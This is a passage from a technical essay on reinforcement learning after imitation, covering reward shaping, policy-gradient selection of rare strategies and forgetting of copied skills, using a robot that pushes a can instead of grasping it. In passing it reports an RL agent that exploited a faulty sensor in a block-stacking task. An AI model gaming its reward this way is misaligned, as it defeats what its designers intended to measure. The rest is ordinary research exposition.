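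The proof is short for an episode that ends. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

When the shaping rewards are added up over an episode of any length, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. If the last state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy's return from that starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policies' ranking does not change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop may still earn a positive reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

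The potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why with an example that has two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent prefers the state with a reward of 0 for any γ above about 0.1.

Suppose an engineer wants to encourage the robot to grasp the can, and assigns a potential of 0.5 to every state in which the robot is holding it off the table and zero to all others. With γ at 0.98, a robot that lifts the can after 20 steps gains 0.334 after discounting. It loses a little at each step while it holds the can and the rest when it puts the can down. These discounted losses also total 0.334, so the grasp is still worth 0.364 and the push 0.545.

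In general, a demonstrated strategy that was best or tied for best under the original reward remains so, and one that was worse remains worse by the same margin. A hint built to preserve the optimum therefore cannot protect a demonstrated strategy that scores lower under the original reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, adding a reward of any other form will change the optimum in some environments. To make grasping beat a faster push, the engineer has to use a reward that changes which policies are best.

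### Demonstrations as potentials

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (2015), built a potential from demonstrations. For a given state and action, their method finds the most similar state in which the demonstrator took that action. The potential is 1 if the two states are identical and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as they become less alike. If the action was never demonstrated, the potential is 0. The agent thus earns extra reward for doing what the demonstrator did in similar situations.

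Brys and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole on a moving cart and on a version of the video game Super Mario. On the cart, one demonstration of 128 steps made learning much faster than reward alone. In Mario, the demonstrator was a mediocre agent that averaged under 1,000 points, but a single recorded game from it still sped up learning. They wanted to use demonstrations without assuming that they were any good, so it was an advantage that the agent could abandon a poor demonstrator's habits. They report scores but do not measure how closely the trained agents' play resembled the demonstrations.

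When the shaping potential depends on the action as well as the state, preserving the optimal policy takes an extra step. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), a critic trained on the shaped reward learns the true value of each action minus its potential, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions. Suppose grasping and pushing are each worth 0.5, and grasping has a potential of 0.3 while pushing has a potential of 0. The critic will eventually rate grasping at 0.2 and pushing at 0.5. Without the correction, the agent will prefer pushing, even though the potential was meant to favour grasping.

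In tabular Q-learning, shaping rewards based on a potential Φ(s) that depends only on the state have the same effect as changing the agent's starting values. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns for each state and action. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amount at every update, and under the usual rules for choosing actions the two agents behave identically. Shaping can therefore make learning much faster or slower, but it influences the final policy no more than an initial guess does. The proof covers tables, and for neural networks, where the starting weights determine the initial estimates, the equivalence is only a guide.

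This weakness is sometimes an advantage. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, collected 40 demonstrations of a robot putting a peg into a hole of one shape, then trained the robot on holes of other shapes and in shifted positions. An exact copy of the demonstrated movement could fail every time in the new hole. The team used the demonstrations to estimate the expected return from each state, and used this estimate as the potential. They also trained the estimate towards zero in states far from the demonstrations, so that the robot would search near the demonstrated path. This guided the robot's exploration, while the new task's reward still determined which movement was best. *D-Shape* (2022) also uses a potential to draw the agent towards a demonstrated path without changing the optimal policy.

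### Bonuses with a ceiling

A cruder method adds a fixed, limited bonus for demonstrated steps. In *Learning from Demonstrations with SACR2*, Bujalance Martin, Chekroun and Moutarde (2021) trained a simulated arm to reach a ball, with a reward of R = 100 for success. They put demonstrations in the replay buffer and gave every step of a demonstration except the final one a bonus of about R/(N − 1), where N is the average length of a demonstration. A demonstration therefore had about twice the return of a success without the bonus.

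The agent's own successes received the same bonus as the demonstrations. Whenever the arm reached the ball, the program retroactively added b to each of the last N − 1 steps before success. Without this relabelling, learning became unstable, probably because similar steps carried different rewards depending on whether the agent or the demonstrator had taken them. With it, a successful push would earn the same bonus as a successful grasp, so the bonus does not favour the demonstrated strategy.

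Bujalance and Moutarde (2023), in *Reward Relabelling for combined Reinforcement and Imitation Learning on sparse-reward tasks*, added a ceiling so that the bonuses could not outweigh the reward for success. If L steps receive the bonus, the conditions are

bL ≤ R without discounting, and b(1 + γ + … + γᴸ⁻¹) ≤ Rγᴸ with discounting.

In the can example, with R = 1, L = 50 and no discounting, the largest permitted bonus b is 0.02. At that value, a 50-step grasp returns 2 and a 30-step push returns 1.6. The bonus breaks the tie in favour of the grasp only because the grasp takes longer, and a push that wasted 20 steps before touching the can would also return 2. With γ at 0.98, the largest permitted b is about 0.0115, and even with that bonus the faster push returns more than the grasp, 0.81 against 0.73.

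Bujalance and Moutarde acknowledge that the bonus is not a potential-based reward and may change the optimal policy by favouring routes of at least L steps. They therefore phase it out. They first multiply it by the recent failure rate, so that an agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts gets a tenth of the original bonus, and then reduce it to zero once the success rate stops improving. PIES, an algorithm described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), also shrinks its shaping rewards to zero by the end of training. Once these extra rewards are gone, the agent is maximising only the original reward, and if a faster push earns more than the demonstrated grasp, the agent has no incentive to keep the grasp.

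## How a rare alternative strategy is found and reinforced

Reinforcement learning works only on actions that the policy takes, so a higher reward for pushing the can makes no difference to a robot that never pushes it. Before a new strategy can replace the demonstrated one, it has to occur by accident, succeed, and then become more common than a strategy that initially accounts for nearly all attempts. A small model of the choice between strategies gives a rough estimate of how long this takes.

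### Strategy as a single choice

Suppose the robot chooses one strategy at the start of each attempt, and strategy i succeeds with a fixed probability rᵢ. The policy holds a number θᵢ for each strategy, its preference, and the softmax function converts preferences into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + …].

With a success-only reward and no discounting, the average return is J = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + …. Raising θᵢ slightly increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and reduces the probability πⱼ of each other strategy at the rate πᵢπⱼ. J therefore changes at the rate

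πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)rᵢ − πᵢ × (the sum of πⱼrⱼ over the other strategies) = πᵢ(rᵢ − J).

The policy gradient changes each preference θᵢ in proportion to its effect on J, so θᵢ grows at the rate πᵢ(rᵢ − J). Here rᵢ − J is the strategy's advantage, and the factor πᵢ appears because the agent learns about a strategy only when it tries it.

If every option earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the preferences don't change. They do change if some attempts fail. Suppose a clean grasp and a clean push both earn 1, and a botched attempt earns 0. Both clean options have the advantage 1 − J, but if grasps are ten times as common as pushes, the preference for grasping grows ten times as fast. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that when two strategies are tied for best and some other option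 is worse, the more likely one keeps increasing its lead.

The effect can be large. In an earlier example, 28.5% of a cloned policy's attempts were successful grasps and 3% were successful pushes, so pushes made up nearly a tenth of the successes. If training follows the equation until only 5% of attempts fail, that share falls to about 2%. The natural policy gradient omits the factor πᵢ, so it would keep the original ratio of pushes to grasps. When the strategies are equally good, the plain gradient therefore favors the demonstrated one more strongly than a preference for nearby solutions would.

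### How long a better strategy takes to win

Now suppose that grasping succeeds 30% of the time and pushing 80%, and that the robot pushes in a share p of its attempts. With only these two strategies, the equation makes p grow at the rate p²(1 − p)². Rarity slows the push twice, because the policy seldom tries it and because a small rise in its preference hardly changes a small probability. The time for pushing to reach half of all attempts is

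T = 1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln[(1 − p)/p],

where p is the starting share. One unit of time is one update at a learning rate of 1, or a hundred updates at 0.01.

| Starting share of pushes | Groups of eight attempts with at least one push | Time to reach half, plain gradient | Time to reach half, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 210 | 11 |
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 2,000 | 15 |

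The two methods scale their updates differently, so times are best compared within each column. Under the plain gradient, a strategy that is ten times as rare takes eight to ten times as long. Under the natural gradient, it takes only about five time units longer. Real training runs probably fall between the two, since most use an optimiser that enlarges small gradients.

A better strategy can also fall further behind a worse one at first if the robot sometimes does something worse than either. Suppose it grasps in 90% of attempts, pushes in 1%, and flails in 9%. J is then 0.278, slightly below the 30% success rate of grasping. The preference for grasping grows at 0.9 × 0.022, or about 0.020, and the preference for pushing at 0.01 × 0.522, or about 0.005. The preference for grasping keeps growing faster until flailing becomes rare.

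*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) includes an example in which three options earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and start with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The plain gradient drifted towards the second-best option and took over 7,000 iterations to escape, which Mei and Osband call self-trapping. Their proposed update, which gives little weight to rare actions with negative advantages, escaped much faster. An engineer who wants to keep the demonstrated strategy might prefer the plain gradient because it escapes more slowly.

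A real robot makes many choices in each attempt, which can make learning even slower. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyses a problem with a long series of states. At most of them, the agent's preference for the best action falls for a long time at first, until the agent has learned enough at other states.

### Does the model describe real training?

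The dependence on rarity also appears in group relative policy optimization, the method that Li and colleagues used for the can. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) analyze a version that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, with two competing answers, one of which has probability h. For groups of n attempts, they find that the average push towards the better answer is (n − 1)h(1 − h) times the difference in reward. The policy learns which answer is better only from groups that contain both.

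Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning selects whole strategies. They first trained a small language model to answer in two styles about equally often. One style answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, the model nearly always used the first style. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions were the same apart from the label. Because both styles were common at the start, the experiment confirms that training favours the better strategy but doesn't test the waiting times for a rare one.

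The assumption of fixed success rates is less realistic, because a strategy usually improves with practice. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a language model to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. When the conclusion did not follow, the wrong answer earned a small, certain reward, and the right answer earned a larger one only if the model's supporting work passed a check. In one set of four runs, the right answer initially earned 5% less on average than the wrong one. In each, the model gave the right answer less often at first, but its frequency then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the supporting work improved. In four control runs, right answers were rewarded at random at the model's original success rate, so practice could not increase the reward, and the frequency of right answers fell to 20% or less.

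A clumsy push that starts out slightly worse than a grasp might win in the same way if it improves before it becomes too rare to practise. But the initial disadvantage has to be small. With a different starting model and a disadvantage of 8%, none of three runs recovered within 160 steps.

These results support the earlier explanation that pushing the can succeeded more often than grasping it during training. If the two had been equally reliable from the start, the demonstrated grasp would have had an advantage because it was more common.

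### Where the first successes come from

The simplest source of new behaviour is random action. In the block-stacking task where an agent exploited a faulty sensor, Gulcehre and colleagues ran 256 copies of the agent at once. Each copy took random actions with its own fixed probability, from 0.07% to 40%. In an episode of 250 decisions, the most random copy would take about 100 random actions and the least random usually none. This range lets some copies search widely while others complete a promising attempt.

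Unrelated random actions rarely add up to a new strategy, though. Li and colleagues instead sampled actions from the policy's own probabilities at a temperature of 1.6. If a push requires three unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 10% at the usual temperature of 1.0, then raising the temperature to 1.6 increases the chance of the push from 0.1% to about 0.8%. If the push requires ten such choices, its chance rises about a thousandfold but is still about one in nine million. Raising the temperature therefore helps mainly with strategies that differ from the demonstrated one by a few choices.

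A push may be close to a grasp because a failed copy of the demonstration already contains most of the push. If the gripper closes too early but the arm continues along the copied path towards the pot, it may shove the can there. The model also outputs 25 actions at a time on these tasks, so the arm can keep moving for up to 25 steps before a new camera image affects it. The cloned policy failed in about 72% of its attempts, so such accidents had many chances to happen. Li and colleagues do not describe how the first pushes arose, so this explanation is a guess.

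Once a strategy occurs at all, large batches make training likely to pick it up. A strategy used in 2% of attempts appears in 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, of groups of eight. In a batch of 64 groups, the size that Li and colleagues used, it would appear in nine or ten groups. A strategy used in 0.05% of attempts would appear in about one batch in four.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also gives more weight to rare successes. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 times that of each success when four of the eight succeed. A push that works in a scene where every grasp fails therefore has an unusually large effect on the policy.

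### Settings that encourage exploration

Li and colleagues encouraged this kind of search. They argue that vision-language-action models settle on a narrow set of solutions because their demonstrations are so alike, and that more exploration should uncover others. They raised the temperature and made two changes to the training method.

One method was to keep sampling until every group in the batch contained both successes and failures, so that the policy could learn from every scene.

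The other concerned a limit on how much one round of updates can change an action's probability. The method normally stops rewarding an increase once the probability reaches 1.2 times its previous value, and Li and colleagues raised this ratio to 1.28. The limit matters most for rare actions. Even if every round raises the probability as far as the limit allows, an action that starts at 1% needs about 22 rounds to reach 50% at a ratio of 1.2, compared with about 16 at 1.28.

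Each of the three changes improved success by 10–15% on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated manipulation tasks. Exploration therefore helped the robot succeed, but Li and colleagues measured only success, so the results don't show whether it also produced more strategies. They also did not rerun the can task with the ordinary settings, which would have shown whether pushing depended on the changes.

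### Starting competence

Exploration also needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. Without demonstrations, Li and colleagues' pretrained model learned nothing on any of five RoboTwin tasks. The table shows its success rates before and after reinforcement learning when they first trained it to imitate 100 or 1,000 demonstrations per task.

| Task | 100 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
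| Move a can beside a pot | 9.4% → 51.6% | 28.1% → 61.2% |
| Place an object to the left of another | 7.8% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 45.3% |
| Place an object to the right of another | 7.8% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 37.5% |
| Place a phone on a stand | 10.1% → 18.8% | 17.1% → 39.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | 1.2% → 4.3% | 29.7% → 68.3% |
| Average | 7.3% → 25.4% | 28.2% → 50.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning has little effect below some threshold of initial ability. The bottle task fits this well. If every attempt had a 1.2% chance of success, only about 9% of groups would contain a success, compared with 94% at 29.7%. The phone task fits less well, so initial success is evidently not the only factor. Its success rate started at 10.1% with 100 demonstrations, slightly above the can task's, but rose by 9 percentage points, compared with 42 for the can task.

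Li and colleagues also conclude that a stronger start leads to larger gains. This holds on average, but the weaker starting policy gained more on three of the five tasks, the can task and the two placing tasks. These are also the tasks on which the trained model pushed. Pushing may be easy to find even from a poor starting policy and may soon make up for bad grasping. However, they do not say which strategy the models with 100 demonstrations ended up using, and three tasks are too few to rule out coincidence.

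Reinforcement learning can work with very few demonstrations if the model already succeeds some of the time. On LIBERO-Long, a policy trained on one demonstration per task succeeded 17.3% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 91.7%. A policy cloned on the full set of demonstrations started at 86.5% and reached 98.5%.

### How demonstrations steer the search

Demonstrations can also guide the search when the agent does not start from a cloned policy. Gulcehre and colleagues compared R2D3, which has demonstrations in its replay buffer, with an otherwise identical agent that had none. They looked at behaviour early in training, before either agent could do the tasks reliably.

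In one task, the agent had to push a block of the right colour onto a sensor in the floor. After about 5 billion steps, the agent without demonstrations wandered randomly around the room and rarely moved a block. R2D3 stayed away from the walls and moved the blocks much more, although it did not begin to learn from its own rewards until about 20 billion steps. The demonstrations had led it to the relevant part of the room long before it could finish the task.

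In a task called Baseball, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a pedestal with it, and touch the ball to a sensor to open a door. Gulcehre and colleagues counted how often five agents of each kind reached these milestones. At 0.5 billion steps, no agent earned any reward, but the R2D3 agents had already learned to pick up and raise the bat. The others rarely touched it, and did so even less as training continued. At 4 billion steps, three of the five R2D3 agents earned the reward in almost every episode, and they later became more efficient than the human demonstrators. The other two could not reliably hit the ball.

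This kind of guidance leads an agent towards the objects that the demonstrators used but doesn't restrict what the agent does with them. It therefore makes other strategies that use those objects easier to find, including exploits of flaws such as the faulty sensor. It probably does little to help the agent find strategies that use other objects or another part of the room.

### Creation or selection

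If the cloned policy already pushed occasionally, reinforcement learning only had to select that behaviour; otherwise, training created it. Language-model researchers have argued about this distinction since 2025, mostly using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning solve more problems than their starting models when each gets a single attempt, but fewer when each gets 256. They took this as evidence that training concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce. In contrast, *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), reported that longer training let a model solve some problems that the starting model had failed despite extensive sampling.

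Later work has weakened the argument from pass@k. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested nine public models, including four from the original evidence, and found no statistically significant crossover after correcting for multiple tests. Some starting models had reached the length limit before finishing their answers. With a longer limit and new problems, two small models did fall behind their starting model, but two larger ones did not. Yang traced the losses to the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer.

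Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that some problems the starting model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. A model can therefore gain some new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls.

Experiments that track strategies directly are more informative for robots. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught language models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, working backwards, or a random mixture of the two. Each method suits one of two types of puzzle. After reinforcement learning, the model that knew both methods had learned which to use for each type and reached at least 95% accuracy. Models that knew only one never developed the other and levelled off at about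 50–60%. *Echo Chamber* (2025) also describes selection, with models that learned several answer formats in pretraining and soon settled on one during reinforcement learning.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create a new strategy. They trained a network from scratch to shorten strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. On the harder problems, the one-rule-at-a-time solution was too long for the permitted output. The network first became better at applying single rules, then began to combine several into one valid step, which its training data had never shown. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, but afterward it reliably solved such problems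 within 16.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The combined steps were new, but the network built them from rules it had already learned, and the length limit strongly favoured combining them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models had no such limit. Their training also lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, while the combined steps overtook single rules only after about 12,500 iterations. The evidence is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning selects quickly among existing behaviours and, given enough time and pressure, combines them into new ones.

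A few changed decisions can also produce a large change in behaviour. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a starting model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred next word or word fragment at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' preferences differed. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. A robot might likewise switch from grasping to pushing by changing only the timing of its gripper closing, while keeping most of the copied arm movement.

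### What carries over to robots

The selection results carry over most directly, because Li and colleagues used the same kind of algorithm and reward. The failure to invent a second strategy may not carry over to robots. A language model that only works forwards is unlikely to write a complete backward solution by accident, since that takes many consistent steps. But a robot's mistakes have physical effects, so an arm that misses its grasp can still push the can to the right place. The robot can therefore discover a new strategy by accident, even if its policy never represented pushing as an option.

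A fairly simple experiment could help settle whether training created the push or selected it. Li and colleagues could run their cloned policy on the can task 1,000 times at the training temperature and count the pushes. A strategy used 2% of the time would appear in about 20 runs, which would point to selection. If no pushes appeared, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. Training might still have selected a behaviour that rare, but the behaviour would have taken much longer to appear. An engineer could run the same check before training to see which alternatives training could easily find, although it would miss any that appear only after the policy has improved, as the combined steps did.

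## How copied behaviour is lost without anything better replacing it

A robot may also abandon the demonstrated strategy without finding a better one. Sometimes it never learned the whole strategy from the recordings. In other cases, the first updates of reinforcement learning, or long practice on another part of the task, destroyed what it had learned. The robot may then keep failing, or it may relearn the task in a different way that is no better.

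### Small errors that accumulate

A cloned policy's small errors can build up, because they lead to unfamiliar states where further errors are more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, and an episode lasts T steps. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps and can lead to up to T wrong actions, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε. With ε = 0.1% and T = 150, a policy that never recovers from its first mistake averages about 11 wrong actions per episode. With T = 300, it averages about 41. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, the averages would be 0.15 and 0.3.

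The squared episode length in the bound matters less when the reward only measures success. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the bound is the largest possible return multiplied by Tε. If success earns 1 and failure 0, cloning errors can therefore lower the success rate by at most 15 percentage points at 150 steps and 30 at 300. They also prove that longer episodes need not require more demonstrations with maximum-likelihood cloning, provided that the return stays bounded and a single network used at every step can represent the demonstrator's policy.

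Continuous actions, such as the exact distance to move a hand, can make copying errors grow much faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with episode length, even when the physical system is stable and both the demonstrator and the learned policy act smoothly. If each step enlarged an error by 5%, a deviation of 1 mm would reach about 11 mm after 50 steps and 13 cm after 100. This is a worst case. When Foster and colleagues cloned the behaviour of a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the loss did not grow with episode length.

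Some methods partly remedy this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies policies that output several actions at a time, as the model in the can task does. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) had the demonstrator supply the correct actions for states the learner had reached by itself. With this method, the loss grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps.

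Without such corrections, performance tends to suffer most at the end of a task. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy for a simulated humanoid that sorts shapes into matching holes. The policy succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and most failures came at the final insertion. When reinforcement learning changes what a robot does in such situations, it may not be overwriting a demonstrated strategy. If the robot has knocked the can somewhere no demonstrator put it, for example, the recordings don't show what to do next.

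### A different body or a better view

Even an accurate copy of the demonstrator's movements may not work on the learner's body. Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot learning from demonstration*, taught a human-like robot arm to swing a pendulum upright and found that mimicking the demonstrated motion was not enough. This is probably because the height of the swing depends on exactly how the hand accelerates, which a robot arm can't reproduce perfectly.

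Atkeson and Schaal instead learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from the robot's own attempts. A planner then computed a movement, and another component learned directly from practice to correct for errors in the model. The robot had to move differently from the demonstration to achieve the same result. Comparing only the movements would therefore make this adaptation look like a loss of the strategy.

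The demonstrator may also know something that the learner doesn't. For example, a scripted expert in a simulator can read the exact position of every object, while the learner may have only camera images. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the cloned one the imitation gap. The researchers prove that the cloned policy averages the expert's behaviour over all the states that look the same to the learner. If the expert goes left in half of these states and right in the rest, the cloned policy chooses a direction at random.

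In one of their examples, the learner starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The best policy for the learner is to walk to one end and turn round if the goal isn't there, but the cloned policy wanders at random until it sees an end. If the corridor extends 20 squares each way and the learner can see one square ahead, the best policy takes 39 steps on average and the cloned policy about 381.

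Reinforcement learning may not repair the damage. In another example, an agent faces four doors. One needs a fixed code, which the agent doesn't know, and opening it earns 1. The other three are unlocked. One of the three earns 2, the other two earn −2, and the good door changes at random each episode. The expert knows which door is good and opens it. The cloned policy picks an unlocked door at random and earns −2/3 on average.

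The learner's best option is to work out the code for the locked door, but no demonstration shows an attempt at that door. Weihs and colleagues conclude that starting from the cloned policy is strictly worse here than starting without imitation, because the agent first has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance. The harm came from copying the behaviour, which the agent has to abandon to reach the best option.

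### A misleading critic

A critic can also disrupt a strategy that the policy has copied well. The danger is greatest at the start of reinforcement learning, when the critic's estimates are least reliable. Behaviour cloning doesn't produce a critic. If an engineer adds an untrained one, its arbitrary first estimates may push the policy in arbitrary directions.

Engineers can first train the critic on recorded steps, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The recordings provide no evidence about actions that nobody took, so the critic may overestimate them. Conservative Q-learning avoids this by lowering the estimates for such actions. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that this can make the critic underestimate the starting policy as well.

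Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 0.8, but the critic's estimate is 0.2. The robot then tries a worse action, worth 0.4. The critic learns the correct value of the new action from experience, so the new action looks twice as good as the old one, and the policy shifts towards it. Performance falls until the critic has corrected its other estimates. In a simulated task of putting a ball in a bowl, success recovered while the critic's estimates were rising to a realistic scale.

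The remedy, Cal-QL, limits how far the critic's estimates can fall. Conservative Q-learning adds this term to the critic's training loss, multiplied by a constant:

average Q(s,a) for the policy's actions − average Q(s,a) for the recorded actions.

Cal-QL replaces the first Q(s,a) with max(Q(s,a), V(s)), where V(s) is the return that the policy that produced the recordings obtained from state s. Once an estimate drops below V(s), the term stops lowering it. If V(s) is 0.6 in the example, the action worth 0.4 should no longer look like an improvement.

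Nakamoto and colleagues tested this on 11 simulated tasks. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after online training. The middle column is for agents whose training was conservative on the recordings but not online.

| Task | Conservative throughout | Conservative at first | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 55 → 13 | 48 → 10 | 79 → 99 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 22 → 88 | 29 → 66 | 35 → 92 |
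| Four kitchen chores ("partial" data) | 71 → 75 | 71 → 0 | 67 → 79 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 42 → 29 | 44 → 90 |

All the methods in the table kept training on the old recordings during the second stage. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) examined training without those recordings. On the kitchen task, success under conservative Q-learning fell to nearly 0% at the start of online training and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate also dropped at first, then recovered, but barely improved on its starting level.

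Zhou and colleagues call a temporary drop in performance "unlearning" and a practically irreversible one "forgetting". They trace both to a downward spiral in the critic. To estimate the value of a new step, the critic uses its own estimate for the next state. If that state is unfamiliar, the estimate can be much too low, and the error spreads back to earlier steps. By the time the estimates recover, the policy may have lost its original behaviour.

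Their remedy is to let the unchanged starting policy act for 5,000 steps before any updates, so the critic has some relevant experience to learn from. They then use an ordinary online method without deliberate pessimism. Performance still dips at first but soon recovers. On a real robot that inserts pegs, success rose from 13 in 20 attempts to 20 in 20 after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up.

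These experiments are only indirect evidence about cloned policies, since the starting policies came from offline reinforcement learning. The data included 25 human demonstrations for each hand task, but the real robot's data came from an earlier training run. A misleading critic can't explain why the can-moving robot stopped grasping, because that robot was trained with group relative policy optimization, which doesn't use a critic.

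### Skills that fade without practice

An agent can also forget the later part of a task while it practises the earlier part. The same network weights control its behaviour in both, so an update that improves one can damage the other. Until the agent reaches the later part, it gets no experience that would correct the damage.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a policy with only two weights. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It receives a signal o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back. It moves right with probability σ(wo + b), where w and b are the weights and σ converts any number into a probability.

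Suppose the agent has already learned the way back, and c is 0.1. Training changes b ten times as much as w, so the weights might be b = −3 and w = −0.3. The agent then correctly goes left about 95% of the time on the way back, but it does the same on the way out. Learning the way out raises b to about 3, so the agent then goes right in both phases. If c were 10, training would mainly have changed w, and the agent would already go in the correct direction in both phases.

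The largest loss came in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The starting policy had been trained on 115 billion recorded steps to imitate a rule-based program, and it scored 5,218 points. After ordinary reinforcement learning it scored 647, less than the 776 of an agent trained from scratch. With an added penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, it reached 10,588. An untrained critic probably doesn't explain the collapse, because Wołczyk and colleagues had first trained the critic for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen.

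The cloned policy rarely left the first level of the dungeon, so it seldom practised the skills it had learned for deeper levels. One was solving a box-pushing puzzle, which brings no immediate reward but gives access to useful equipment later. The agent lost this skill as it pursued quicker rewards.

A robotics experiment shows more clearly that the order of practice matters. A simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push another object around a wall. The starting policy already completed the last two stages every time. While it learned the first two, its success on the last two collapsed, and overall it learned no faster than a policy trained from scratch. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a loss to rehearse the old behaviour, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. When they instead put the two familiar stages first, ordinary training caused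 no forgetting.

They then measured how much the old skills sped up learning, on a scale where 0 means no faster than learning from scratch and 1 is the maximum. With one unfamiliar stage before the two familiar ones, ordinary training scored only 0.18 and 0.28 on the familiar stages. With four, it scored about 0 and 0.03.

An agent that relearns a lost skill may not return to its old strategy. On the wall-pushing stage, the arm eventually succeeded again, but the trained policy still gave the original actions a lower probability than before. Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned a different solution. Forgetting can therefore cause an agent to replace its old strategy even if the new one is no better.

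Only the NetHack agent started from a cloned policy, while the others started from policies trained with reinforcement learning. There is also reason to expect less forgetting of this kind in the can task. NetHack rewards progress early in the game, so an agent can improve its score without reaching the deeper levels. With a success-only reward and group relative policy optimization, a group of attempts changes the policy only if at least one attempt succeeds, and a successful attempt includes the end of the task. Rewarding the completion of each stage separately would bring the risk back.

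### Do large pretrained models forget too?

Large vision-language-action models do forget, but most of the evidence concerns general abilities lost while the models learn to copy demonstrations. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Actions as Language* that training a vision-language model on robot recordings often weakens its reasoning and its understanding of images and text. They attribute this to the difference between robot data and the internet data the model was originally trained on. To prevent this, they describe the robot's actions in ordinary language and train only a small set of added weights. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) also describes a large loss of vision-language ability, and tries to restore that ability afterwards by merging model weights, without further training.

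This loss could affect which strategy a robot uses. If the model no longer distinguishes well between "pick up the can" and "push the can", the instruction has less influence on whether the robot grasps the can. Neither paper tests this during reinforcement learning.

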